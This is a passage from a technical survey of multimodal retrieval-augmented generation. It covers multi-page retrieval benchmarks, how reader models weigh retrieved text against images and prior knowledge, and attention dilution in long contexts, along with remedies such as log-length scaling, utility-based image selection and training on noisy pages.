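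Xu and colleagues didn't ask for each fact separately, so their results can't settle the question for document pages. A full test would ask for each fact separately, repeat those questions because a few answers change whenever the prompt does, and give the reader model both facts as typed text. Errors that remain with typed text can't come from misreading the page.

### Retrieving the complete set of pages

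The reader can only combine pages that it receives. Many retrieval scores give partial credit for finding one of two needed pages, but *VL-DocIR* (Ott, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a search as successful only if it returns every page the question needs. The benchmark tests only the retriever. It has 271,760 questions and 388,548 page images from Wikipedia, scientific and medical papers, and proxy statements, which US companies send to shareholders before a vote.

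The table shows how often one of their best systems placed the complete set in its top five results.

| Where the evidence is | Complete set in top five |
|---|---|
| One item on one page | 93.4% |
| Several items on one page | 94.4% |
| Adjacent pages of one document | 71.4% |
| Nearby pages of one document | 69.0% |
| Distant pages of one document | 66.3% |
| Pages in different documents | 27.6% |

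Compounding explains only a small part of the drop here. If the system found each of two pages 93.4% of the time, independently, it would find both 87% of the time. One likely reason for the much lower actual figures is that a single search has to match two different pages, each covering only part of the question. Pages that loosely match the whole question can push them out of the top five. In one example about space missions, a retriever found one of the two needed pages and filled the other places with pages about the wrong missions.

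Some labels are wrong, but a manual check found 88.5% of the cross-document entries entirely correct, so the errors are too few to explain the result. A vision-language model generated the questions, and other pages may contain the same facts without being labelled as evidence. The true success rate across documents is therefore probably somewhat higher than 27.6%. But Ott and colleagues included only one proxy statement per company to limit repetition, which probably made the searches easier.

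Adding a score for the whole document to each page's score raised ColPali's average success rate in the top ten from 49.1% to 65.7%, but this mainly helps when all the evidence is in one document. When the evidence is spread across documents, splitting the question into parts and searching for each separately can work better. The best cross-document results from any method were still only 50.9% on Wikipedia and 18.0% to 28.0% on the other three sources.

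*KoViDoRe* (Choi, Song and Sung, 2026) also tests only the retriever, on 706 questions about Korean public documents. Each question has an average of 2.94 relevant pages. The measure, nDCG@10, gives partial credit for finding some of the relevant pages and more credit for placing them near the top. The best of 21 retrievers averaged 55.0 out of 100. The two retrievers examined in more detail generally scored lower on questions with more relevant pages.

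KoViDoRe is weaker evidence that multi-page searches are hard, because language also strongly affects its scores. Training one retriever on Korean documents raised its score from 29.5 to 52.8. The number of relevant pages doesn't explain the differences between subjects. Economics questions had the fewest relevant pages, 2.55 on average, but the best score on them was 24.5, lower than for any other subject.

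Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) measure the retriever and the reader separately in *VisDoM*. Their benchmark, VisDoMBench, has 2,271 questions, each with about eight documents totalling 129 pages on average. The best retriever took most of the five pages it retrieved from the right document for 96.9% of questions, but the best reader, GPT-4o, averaged only about 50 on F1, the word-overlap score.

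The reader doesn't cause all of that difference. A search can find the right document but miss the right page, and F1 gives a low score to a correct answer worded differently from the reference. The benchmark also hardly tests combining evidence across documents, because Suri and colleagues rewrote ambiguous questions so that only one document could answer each, leaving the others as distractors. *CrossModalQA* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier benchmarks often use short chains of evidence or give the reader a small set of candidates.

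None of these tests measures a whole pipeline on evidence from different documents, but we can roughly estimate its accuracy. If the retriever returns the complete set for 27.6% of questions and the reader answers 49.9% of those correctly, matching Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy with gold pages, the pipeline gets about 14% right. A perfect reader would raise this to 27.6%, and a perfect retriever to 49.9%. The two figures come from different collections, but they suggest that retrieval limits accuracy more than reading does when the evidence is in several documents.

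### Retrieved evidence and what the model already knows

Readers also have to combine retrieved evidence with their own knowledge from training. Let a be a model's accuracy without retrieval, r the share of its right answers that stay right when it receives retrieved passages, and c the share of its wrong answers that the passages correct. Its accuracy with retrieval is then

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)\,c$$

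A model has a low c if it ignores good evidence and a low r if it relies on bad evidence, and overall accuracy can hide both problems.

*M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models kept their right answers and corrected their wrong ones when given five Wikipedia passages. The models answered multiple-choice questions about photographs of food and other cultural subjects from around the world. When the passages were poor, models kept only 40% to 60% of their right answers. With the most relevant passages, they kept 95% to 100% and corrected 80% to 90% of their wrong answers.

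Larger models gained less from retrieval. They were less easily misled by poor passages but also corrected fewer mistakes when the passages were good. Anugraha and colleagues attribute this to stronger prior beliefs. They describe the overall effect inconsistently, writing in the caption of their main chart that retrieval helped at every size, but in the text that the largest models did as well or better without it.

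The gain is smaller partly because larger models have fewer mistakes to correct. If two models both have r = 0.95 and c = 0.60, one that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 78%, while one that starts at 75% rises only to 86%. The larger models' lower correction rates may also reflect harder questions, since the ones a strong model gets wrong are probably difficult even with a good passage. Comparing correction rates on questions that both models initially got wrong would be a fairer test of whether larger models are less likely to change a wrong answer.

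Small models seem to have both problems. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave them passages that contained the answer. With these passages, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without them, or about 21% under more lenient scoring. It also got wrong 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. By the formula, the passages raised its accuracy by about four points. Ordinary search results lowered its accuracy by about three points.

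The 14.6% figure probably exaggerates how badly small models use evidence. A passage counted as evidence if it contained the answer's words, even in an unrelated context, so a passage about Denmark's butter exports could count for any question whose answer is Denmark. Half of the questions came from HotpotQA, where one passage is often not enough. In 24% of its failures, the 7B model declined to answer, which may have been reasonable. Repantis and colleagues got 51.5% exact matches from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B with a true gold snippet, compared with 10.0% here. However, their questions were different and included some the model might already have known.

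Pandey also concludes that, in models below 7 billion parameters, the presence of a passage does the harm, regardless of its quality. The evidence for this is thin. The 3B model kept 54.4% of its right answers when given passages that contained the answer and 46.4% when given search results. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that quality has no effect.

### When the text and the picture disagree

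A system can correct one of these errors and make the other worse. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) asked simple questions about photographs, such as which animal is shown, and supplied a caption as the retrieved document. With a correct caption, four open models answered 92.5% to 94.2% of questions correctly. When the caption named the wrong thing, they changed 35% to 71% of those right answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested on fewer questions, changed 34%.

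Following a false caption isn't always unreasonable, since the model can't know that it is false and the photograph may be unclear. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore compared each model with an ideal observer, which weighs each source by how strongly it favours an answer. If the photograph alone makes a dog nine times as likely as a cat, and the caption alone makes a cat four times as likely as a dog, the combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the dog. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

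$$\log\frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{cat})} = w_I x_I + w_T x_T$$

Here $x_I$ and $x_T$ are the evidence from the image and the text, each measured by showing it to the model alone. The ideal observer gives both a weight of 1. InternVL3's weights were 0.90 for the image and 0.61 for the text, while LLaVA-1.6's were 0.63 and 0.78. In the example, the ideal observer gives the dog a probability of 69%, while InternVL3 would give it 76% and LLaVA-1.6 would give it 58%. The ideal sum explained only 35% to 56% of the variation in the models' preferences, so the weights are a rough description.

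Some answers that match the text reflect a model's bias toward those answers rather than reliance on the text. When the researchers swapped what the photograph showed with what the caption said, LLaVA-1.6 gave the same answer before and after the swap in 41% of pairs. In another 41%, it gave the caption's answer both times.

The researchers then tested two ways to protect a model from false captions. They asked each question with and without the caption. When the answers differed, one method kept the image-only answer, which is equivalent to not retrieving at all, and the other kept the more confident answer. The table shows approximate accuracy in percent when the caption was false, and when the caption was correct but the photograph was heavily blurred.

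| Reader | False caption: no check | Image-only answer | More confident answer | Blurred photo: no check | Image-only answer | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 54 | 73 | 65 | 97 | 44 | 94 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44 | 74 | 64 | 97 | 50 | 94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32 | 75 | 50 | 95 | 47 | 92 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 24 | 68 | 46 | 95 | 44 | 86 |

Ignoring the caption helps every model when the caption is false, but roughly halves accuracy when the caption is right and the photograph is unreadable. Keeping the more confident answer helps less with false captions, but avoids most of that drop in accuracy. A pipeline that often retrieves wrong or outdated pages needs a check of this kind, or a filter that removes bad pages before they reach the reader model. These measures won't help if the reader model ignores good pages. In that case, it needs training or prompts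 that make it use the evidence.

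## Why attention spreads as the context grows

Removing irrelevant pages before they reach the reader also shortens its prompt, which could help on its own by reducing attention dilution. The further the relevant token's score is above the others, the less attention each extra token takes.

### One relevant token among many

Suppose the reader needs the token "48" from Norvik's 2021 table, and its attention score is D points above that of every other token. Call the other tokens neutral and set their scores to zero. If the context has N tokens, softmax gives the relevant one a share of

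$$w = \frac{e^D}{e^D + N - 1}$$

At D = 8, $e^D$ is about 2,981, so the relevant token counts for as much as 2,981 neutral ones. It gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, but only 3% among 100,000. Solving for D gives the advantage that would keep the share constant:

$$D = \log\frac{w}{1-w} + \log(N-1)$$

The first term doesn't depend on N, so D has to grow logarithmically with the context length, by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase. The table assumes 500 tokens per page.

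| Tokens | Pages | Share at D = 8 | D needed for a 75% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 3% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

Real pages also contain tokens that nearly match, such as the figures in Norvik's other research tables. Ten tokens with a score of 7 add $10e^7$, or about 11,000, to the denominator, the same amount as 22 pages of neutral tokens. In a context of 1,000 tokens, ten near-matches cut the relevant token's share from 75% to 20%. Deleting every neutral token would raise the share only to 21%.

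Hard negatives and length can therefore both do harm by enlarging the same denominator. The formula also gives a steep first drop like the one Gao and colleagues found when they added hard negatives to text. The first of the ten near-matches causes 30% of the total fall in the share. Removing five of the ten raises the share only from 20% to 32%, which fits their finding that a filter has to remove most of the hard negatives to help much.

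### What softmax makes unavoidable

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention must eventually spread out under fairly general conditions. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a context of n tokens. The share of any token i then lies within these limits:

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

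Here θ is the temperature, which divides every score before softmax. Lower temperatures make attention sharper. If δ and θ stay fixed while n grows, every share shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The proof needs δ to stay within a fixed limit however long the input is. This holds if the input tokens come from a finite vocabulary, the layers between the attention steps are continuous functions, and the temperature is above zero. Each attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer) must also be able to cover the whole context. The finite vocabulary is needed only to limit the scores, and pixel values have limits too, so the argument should extend to visual tokens.

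The theorem doesn't give the length at which attention becomes too thin to be useful. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread δ on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, and it averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B. With that spread, a head could give a single token at most about 7% of its attention. But the largest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, enough in principle to keep attention concentrated even in a context of a trillion tokens. The proof therefore doesn't show that the sharpest heads must fail at the context lengths now in use.

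They also trained a tiny model with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 random numbers and report its label. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 numbers, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, compared with 10% for guessing. Lowering the temperature when attention was spread out raised accuracy with 1,024 numbers only to 57.7%; sharper attention helps little when a wrong item has the highest attention score.

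Near-matches probably explain part of this decline. The average gap between the two largest of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.06, but with 16,384 numbers it shrinks to 0.00006. So a larger set adds neutral items and also makes the best item harder to tell from the second best.

### Sharpening attention in longer contexts

Because D has to grow like log N, one remedy is to multiply all the scores by s log N, where s is a constant. The relevant token's share then becomes roughly

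$$w \approx \frac{1}{1 + N^{1-sD}}$$

and stays high in long contexts as long as sD is above 1. Suppose the designer sets s so that scores are unchanged at 1,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the scores grow by two thirds, and a token with D = 8 gets 86% of the attention instead of 3%. With ten near-matches in the context, it gets only 33%.

Using a simplified model, Chen, Lin and colleagues found in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) that the critical rate of growth for attention scaling is log N, where N is the context length. If the scaling grows more slowly, the tokens' internal representations become alike, and if it grows faster, each token ends up attending only to itself. Chen and colleagues use this result to justify the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows.

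But Hayase and Karakida (2026) argue in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that log N isn't the right rate for every pattern of scores. The sharpening a head needs depends on how many other tokens score close to the top one. For each distance t below the top score, they count the tokens within that distance and divide the logarithm of the count by t. The largest of these values sets the scale of the sharpening needed.

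In the example with D = 8, neutral tokens give log(1,000)/8, or 0.86, in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1.44 in a context of 100,000. Ten near-matches scoring one point below the top give log(11)/1, or 2.40. By this measure, attention needs more sharpening with ten similar figures than with 100,000 unrelated tokens.

They also found different best rates in their experiments. On inputs beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text best when the scaling grew as log N raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. A small GPT model trained from scratch learned a rate closer to the square root of log N. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a different law, a power of N, for tokens scattered at random, because more of them land close to the query as the context grows.

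### Ten thousand documents in one prompt

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of dilution in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to act as the retriever. Its prompt contains a whole collection of documents, each with a random four-digit code, and the model writes the code of the document that answers the question.

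BlockSearch processes each document separately, and only the question attends to all of them. Position numbers restart with every document, so adding documents doesn't increase the distance between the question and the evidence in the model's numbering. Greater distance therefore can't cause the losses.

Each training prompt had 256 documents. The researchers tested the model on 500 to 10,000 documents (about 47,000 to 950,000 tokens), using web search questions from MS MARCO. At layer 19 of 28, where the model settles on the first digit, they calculated how much of the layer's output came from the gold document.

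| Documents | Correct answers | Gold document's share of layer output | At least one head ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 8% |

The layer's output shrank by only about a third, because content from the wrong documents replaced content from the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads still ranked the gold document first for a third of the questions, more often than the model answered correctly. This is a generous test, since the model would also need a way to select the right head. One results table in the paper reports nearly 100% on the same measure for every number of documents, which contradicts the layer-by-layer analysis.

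Dilution, in the narrow sense of having more documents in the context, explains only part of the collapse. In the heads that retrieve, the gold document's share of attention fell from 0.82 to 0.002, so its odds against all the other documents fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having twenty times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20, which alone would have left the gold document with a share of about 0.19. The remaining factor of 140 comes from the fall in its score relative to the others.

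The gold document's top score fell from 25.3 to 13.9. Since the model processes each document separately, adding others can hardly change the gold document's representation. The question's representation must have changed, probably because earlier layers had already mixed in content from thousands of wrong documents. The layer's outputs for different questions were also much more alike with 10,000 documents than with 500. Dilution in one layer may therefore weaken the scores in the next.

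### Two repairs and what they recover

Gollapudi and colleagues tried two fixes. The first is log-length scaling, in which each layer learns its own value of s during training. The second, document-level sparse attention, uses the attention scores in layer 16 to pick 256 documents and excludes the rest from later layers. With 10,000 documents, this selection kept the gold document for 96.2% of questions, so attention still separated the gold document from most of the collection when the model's answers were almost always wrong.

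The table gives the percentage of correct answers. An ordinary retriever built from the same base model serves as a comparison.

| Method | MS MARCO, 500 | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| With log-length scaling | 95.5 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| With sparse attention | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| With both | 95.5 | 20.5 | 97.5 | 72.5 |
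| Ordinary retriever | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |

The paper's text gives 20.0% instead of 20.5% for the combined method on MS MARCO, but both figures are far above 0.2%. Log-length scaling is a more specific test of dilution than sparse attention because it keeps every document in the prompt. Sparse attention also limits the later layers to 256 documents, the number used in training, so some of its benefit may come from matching the training conditions.

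A third method, which adds a constant to the softmax denominator, reached only 2.5% on MS MARCO and 1.0% on HotpotQA with 10,000 documents. It lowers all the attention shares by the same factor, so it can't increase the gold document's share relative to the others.

The ordinary retriever scores each document separately, so diluted attention cannot explain its losses, yet it still fell by 75 points on MS MARCO. The larger collections contain more hard negatives, up to 24 collected for each question, which make the correct document harder for any method to identify. HotpotQA is stronger evidence of a problem specific to reading all the documents together, because the ordinary retriever lost only about 20 points there while BlockSearch lost nearly all its accuracy.

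### From a small model to a working reader

BlockSearch is a very small model, and the largest test has about forty times as many documents as its training prompts. The researchers repeated the analysis with an even smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, and found the same collapse. Without special training, Gemini-3-flash's accuracy on MS MARCO fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000.

They present this as evidence that the collapse isn't specific to their model. But Gemini stayed within about four points of the ordinary retriever at every size, and the ordinary retriever can't suffer from dilution, so harder competition could explain nearly all of Gemini's loss. Nobody outside Google can measure Gemini's attention to check.

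Most retrieval prompts are also much shorter. Twenty page images at 2,145 tokens each total about 43,000 tokens. This is slightly less than BlockSearch's smallest test, in which the gold document still supplied most of the layer's output. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect needle-test scores show that even very long prompts don't always cause a collapse. The measurements make dilution a plausible cause of failure at extreme lengths, but they don't show that it explains a drop between five and ten pages.

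### When retrieved text competes with an image

A vision-language model also divides its attention between text and images. *When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about photographs that require outside knowledge. Adding relevant retrieved text reduced the image's share of attention in the last layer by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. With the added text, the models also gave wrong answers to some questions they had answered correctly from the photograph alone.

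Any added text takes some attention from the image, so a smaller share isn't necessarily a fault. A second finding is harder to explain by dilution. Within the image, attention moved from the relevant parts to the background. In a single head, the ratio between two tokens' shares is

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = e^{s_i - s_j}$$

which other tokens don't affect unless they change the scores. Retrieved text must therefore have changed how the model scored different parts of the image.

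The proposed remedy, MAD-RAG, puts the question both before and after the retrieved text. It then mixes the first copy's attention output, which the retrieved text can't affect, into the second copy's. These are accuracies on OK-VQA, in percent.

| Order of the prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, text | 65.46 | 63.80 |
| Image, text, question | 68.17 | 61.92 |
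| Image, question, text, question | 69.65 | 63.85 |
| The same, with attention mixing | 70.22 | 64.91 |

For LLaVA, repeating the question accounted for 4.19 of the 4.76 points gained, without directly changing attention. Qwen gained almost nothing from the repetition and about one point from the mixing. The paper's headline figure is that the method corrected up to 74.68% of the answers that retrieval had made wrong. That figure covers only questions the models got wrong with the standard prompt, and any change to the prompt would probably correct some of those.

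MAD-RAG helped more on another set of questions, InfoSeek, when LLaVA-1.5 received more text. Without MAD-RAG, the model's accuracy fell from 24.2% with one passage from a real search to 15.7% with three and 9.9% with five. With MAD-RAG, it fell only from 27.3% to 22.8% and then 21.2%. However, LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra text from the effect of worse passages.

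*Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models* concludes nearly the opposite, that models attend to images too much and use retrieved knowledge too little. Its method, ALFAR, shifts attention from visual tokens to relevant retrieved text and adjusts the balance between retrieved knowledge and what the model learned in training. The paper reports large gains over earlier methods.

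When Zhao and colleagues ran ALFAR on InfoSeek, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 45.7% to 48.1% but lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 44.0% to 38.7%. These results call for some caution because ALFAR rivals their own method, but the difference between models is plausible. Basavaraj and Chandel also found that models differ, with InternVL3 giving too little weight to text and LLaVA-1.6 too little to images. The diagnoses behind ALFAR and its rival also concern different layers, since Zhao and colleagues measured the last layer and, by their account, the bias ALFAR targets appears in early ones.

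Other work supports giving images more attention, at least in some tasks. *The Cost of Context* (2026) also reports that retrieved text can make a model abandon a correct visual answer, and that strengthening attention to the image restores accuracy. In *RAVE*, Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models with an adjustable bonus on the scores of visual tokens. Accuracy rose by 3 points on average, and most on tasks that depend on fine visual detail, including charts and document pages.

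The model's own output can also dilute attention to an image. In *Persistent Visual Memory*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B for extremely detailed descriptions and tracked attention as the text grew. The image's share of attention fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tokens written, and later levelled off. They then added a separate attention branch that covers only the image, so text can't reduce the image's share there, and average accuracy rose by 4.8%. The branch also added parameters and training, so the gain can't be attributed to reduced dilution alone. Still, a long chain of reasoning could weaken a model's attention to the page it is reasoning about.

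### Why position matters

Attention also depends on where a token is. In most current readers, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, a rule called causal masking. Suppose each token in a three-token context divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. After two layers, its content is 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the second token already contained part of the first.

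Transformers also add the attention output to each token's existing content. If each layer keeps half of the old content, the final mixture in the example becomes 32%, 24% and 44%. The first and last tokens now have more influence than the middle one, a small version of the U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle*.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the same shape for untrained deep networks. Trained models can depart from it, and Chowdhury doesn't claim the bias is permanent.

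*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that common versions of position encoding, the part of the model that represents the order of tokens, favour nearby tokens, which partly offsets the advantage of early ones. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine all three effects in one calculation. Across 30 pairings of models and datasets, its results were about 85% closer to the measured influence of each position than those of simpler versions.

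These theories predict how much influence a position tends to have, which isn't the same as accuracy. In SynthDocBench, the part of the document where vision-language models did worst on charts varied by model, so training and input format probably also matter.

### Do attention shares explain answers?

A token can receive a large share of attention without affecting the answer much. *Attention is not explanation*, the title of a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, is now a common way to make this point. Attention multiplies each share by the content the token passes on, so a large share can have no effect if the token has little useful content. In many BlockSearch heads, the identical opening token of every document receives much of the attention, though it contains no information about which document is right.

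Information can also reach the answer indirectly. In the knockout experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it mostly passed through the question's tokens. Zhao and colleagues studied the same model, among others, but measured last-layer attention from the token being generated. They may therefore have measured the fall in attention where attention has little effect on the answer.

The best reply to the objection comes from experiments that change attention and check whether the answers change. Gollapudi and colleagues did this with log-length scaling, and measured each document's contribution to the layer's output as well as its raw share of attention. Attention clearly matters in BlockSearch, but a reader can answer correctly even when the gold document's share is small. With 10,000 documents, log-length scaling raised that share only from 0.2% to 1.9%, yet correct answers rose from 0.2% to 16.5%.

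### Losses that dilution doesn't explain

The clearest exception to dilution is that Du and colleagues found a loss even with irrelevant tokens masked, since masked tokens can't dilute attention. Conversely, small models still solved a maths problem at the end of 64,000 tokens of other text, although simple dilution should have caused a loss unless D was already very large.

Dilution also wrongly predicts that false leads do less harm in longer prompts. In the example with D = 8, ten near-matches cut the relevant token's share by 55 percentage points among 1,000 tokens but by less than half a point among 100,000, where its share is already tiny. Chroma found that the same few false leads did more harm as the input grew. Accuracy needn't change linearly with attention, but length and similarity seem to interact in a way the formula doesn't capture.

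Models can also attend to the right place and still fail. *Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "localization-without-utilization" in models that read text from images. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces similar errors to text tokens that attend too much to irrelevant parts of the image. That would be a form of dilution, but it can't fully explain the errors when the model has too few visual tokens to tell a 48 from a 45.

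Nor does dilution explain why models counted worse when Das and colleagues spread the same objects over more photographs without lengthening the input.

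## What the remedies reveal about the causes

No single mechanism explains all of these losses, so another way to identify the causes is to test which remedies work. If distracting pages cause the wrong answers, removing them while keeping the gold pages should restore the correct answers. If missing evidence is the cause, retrieving more of the needed pages should improve results even with the same number of distractors. If the reader never learned to handle irrelevant pages, training it with such pages should help even when the input stays the same.

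Most remedies, including recite-first prompting, consistency training and MAD-RAG, change several things at once. Log-length scaling and higher page resolution come closer to isolating one cause, because both leave every page in the prompt.

### Choosing images by usefulness

A retriever picks items that resemble the question, and Norvik's 2020 research table resembles a question about 2021 almost as much as the right table does. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose choosing images by how much they help the reader instead. They define the utility of a candidate image c for a question q as its information gain:

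$$\text{Utility}(c) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid c, q)\,\|\,P(Y \mid q)\big)$$

Here P(Y | q) is the reader's probability distribution over possible answers without the image, and P(Y | c, q) is its distribution with the image. The formula uses the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as consistency training.

Suppose Norvik's reader starts out assigning 50% probability each to €48 million and €45 million. Page 31 raises the probability of €48 million to 90%, which gives the page a utility of 0.37. But if the 2020 table instead raises the probability of €45 million to 90%, it also has a utility of 0.37. Information gain measures how far an item changes the answer, not whether the change is right. Luo and colleagues deal with this by assuming that no candidate is harmful, but hard negatives violate that assumption.

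Their procedure is simpler than the definition. A small model of about 2 billion parameters judges whether each candidate image is helpful for answering the question. The system ranks the images by the model's score for the answer "True" and passes the top few to the reader. They prove that this ranking agrees with information gain if no candidate is harmful and if an image shifts the answer further the more helpful it is. In practice, the helpfulness question could work better than the formula, because a model can answer that a misleading image is unhelpful.

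The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MRAG-Bench, a set of 1,353 questions about photographs. With no retrieved images it scored 59.4%.

| How the system chose the images | 1 image | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, CLIP-L | 57.8 | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| Similarity, GME (a newer model) | 64.4 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| Helpfulness score | 65.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Human labels | 64.8 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

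Every method in a column supplies the same number of images, so length is unlikely to explain the differences. The choice of image matters, since adding one image picked by CLIP-L slightly lowered performance overall. But swapping a bad image for a good one adds evidence and removes a distractor at the same time. A test that kept the gold images in place and changed only the others would separate the two effects. The advantage over GME is only 0.5 to 2.1 points, so a better similarity model recovers most of the same loss.

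The candidates in this test always included the human-labelled images, which makes selection easier than in a real search. Luo and colleagues report that performance stayed stable when the candidates came from a retriever alone.

Better selection can't fix every failure. On Visual-RAG, a second set of 374 questions, Ovis2.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B each lost about six points when given three human-labelled images instead of one, while Qwen3-VL-8B gained nearly four. The added images were supposed to be relevant, so some reader models seem to perform worse with several images even when none is an obvious distractor.

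### Letting the reader pick its own images

*ReToken* (Xiao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen3-VL-8B is the reader, the attention scores it already computes rarely identify the relevant images without a separate retriever. On first-person videos with about 240 candidate frames each, ranking frames by attention put a frame from the right part of the video first only 5.1% of the time, averaged over the model's layers. Among 50 photographs, the same method picked the right one 1.8% of the time, compared with 2% for random choice.

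Attention may still hold a useful signal. The method averages over all the words of the question and all the tokens of a frame, which could hide the signal from a single word or attention head. In BlockSearch, a few heads still ranked the gold document first after the model's answers had become mostly wrong. When the attention method could keep 32 video frames instead of one, the reader answered almost as well with it (59.8%) as with ReToken (60.6%).

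ReToken compares tokens' "values" instead of attention scores. A token's value is the content it passes to the tokens attending to it. Xiao and colleagues found that values were better for matching when the search phrase was precise. With a phrase such as "a cow", comparing values found the right one of two images 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.7% for attention scores. The advantage disappeared when the search phrase was the whole question.

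They therefore add one learned token to the end of the question. Training on labelled examples teaches this token to match the average value of a relevant image, while the rest of the model stays as it was. The reader runs once to choose the images and again to answer from those alone. These are its accuracies on Visual Haystacks, where each question needs one photograph and the answer is yes or no:

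| Photographs | Answer from all | Answer from ReToken's choice | Answer from the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| 50 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 80.7 |

With 50 photographs, the reader scores 29.2 points lower than when it sees only the right one. ReToken recovers 13.4 of these points, and a perfect choice of photograph would recover another 8.7. The remaining 7.1 are lost even when the reader answers from the right photograph alone, because the system reuses the result stored from the first run, in which the photograph's tokens had already attended to the images before it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the tokens picked up distracting information. Huynh and colleagues found that distractors act mainly through the question's text, so distraction through the photograph's tokens would be a smaller, separate route.

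An image's position in the input could also contribute. Selection removes competing images, but it also shortens the input. Replacing the other 49 photographs with black images would show how much of the loss comes from their content.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the reader's first three layers on the same data, which serves as a control. With 50 photographs and no selection, this version scored 64.2%, 5.6 points more than the original. Adding selection raised the score to 75.0%. Training on similar questions therefore helps, but selection adds more.

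On LVBench, a test with videos averaging over an hour, the gain came from better coverage. The reader received 100 frames either way, and its accuracy rose from 40.6% with evenly spaced frames to 48.6% with frames selected by ReToken. The improvement was largest on questions about a particular piece of information. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points on summarisation, which needs evidence from the whole video. That drop is only three of 58 questions, but it is what one would expect from discarding most of the video.

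### Training on noisy pages

Training examples for vision-language models mostly contain images that matter to the question, so models get little practice at ignoring irrelevant ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to change this in *SURf*, using LLaVA-1.5. They collected questions the model had got wrong and asked them again with similar captioned images. Images that led the model to the correct answer became positive examples, and the others became negative examples. They trained the model on 2,000 questions with both kinds of image.

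Before training, retrieval lowered the 7B model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image classification test, from 81.5% to 79.7%. After training, the model scored 83.5% with retrieval. When Sun and colleagues added very dissimilar images, the trained model fell to 80.9% and the untrained one to 75.6%. Training seems to have reduced the harm from bad images, but filtering out dissimilar images also raised the untrained model's accuracy to 82.2%. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same 2,000 questions without retrieved images, which would show how much of the gain came from practice on the questions alone.

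Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale with document pages in *Doc-REFRAG*. Their training set, DocLongRAG, has 343,474 questions with an average of 37.4 page images each. For every gold page, a retriever found similar pages elsewhere in the collection. In a manual check of 500 questions, about the first two or three results often still helped with the answer, so the researchers skipped the top three and used the next 20 to 30 as hard negatives.

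The model itself also compresses pages. It merges each page's 324 visual tokens in groups of three, then a small selector restores the original tokens for the 20% of groups that look most useful for the question. This leaves about 150 tokens per page. Restoring the same number of groups at random lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks from 57.5% to 38.8%. Accuracy evidently depends on which parts of a page keep full detail, and not only on the length of the input.

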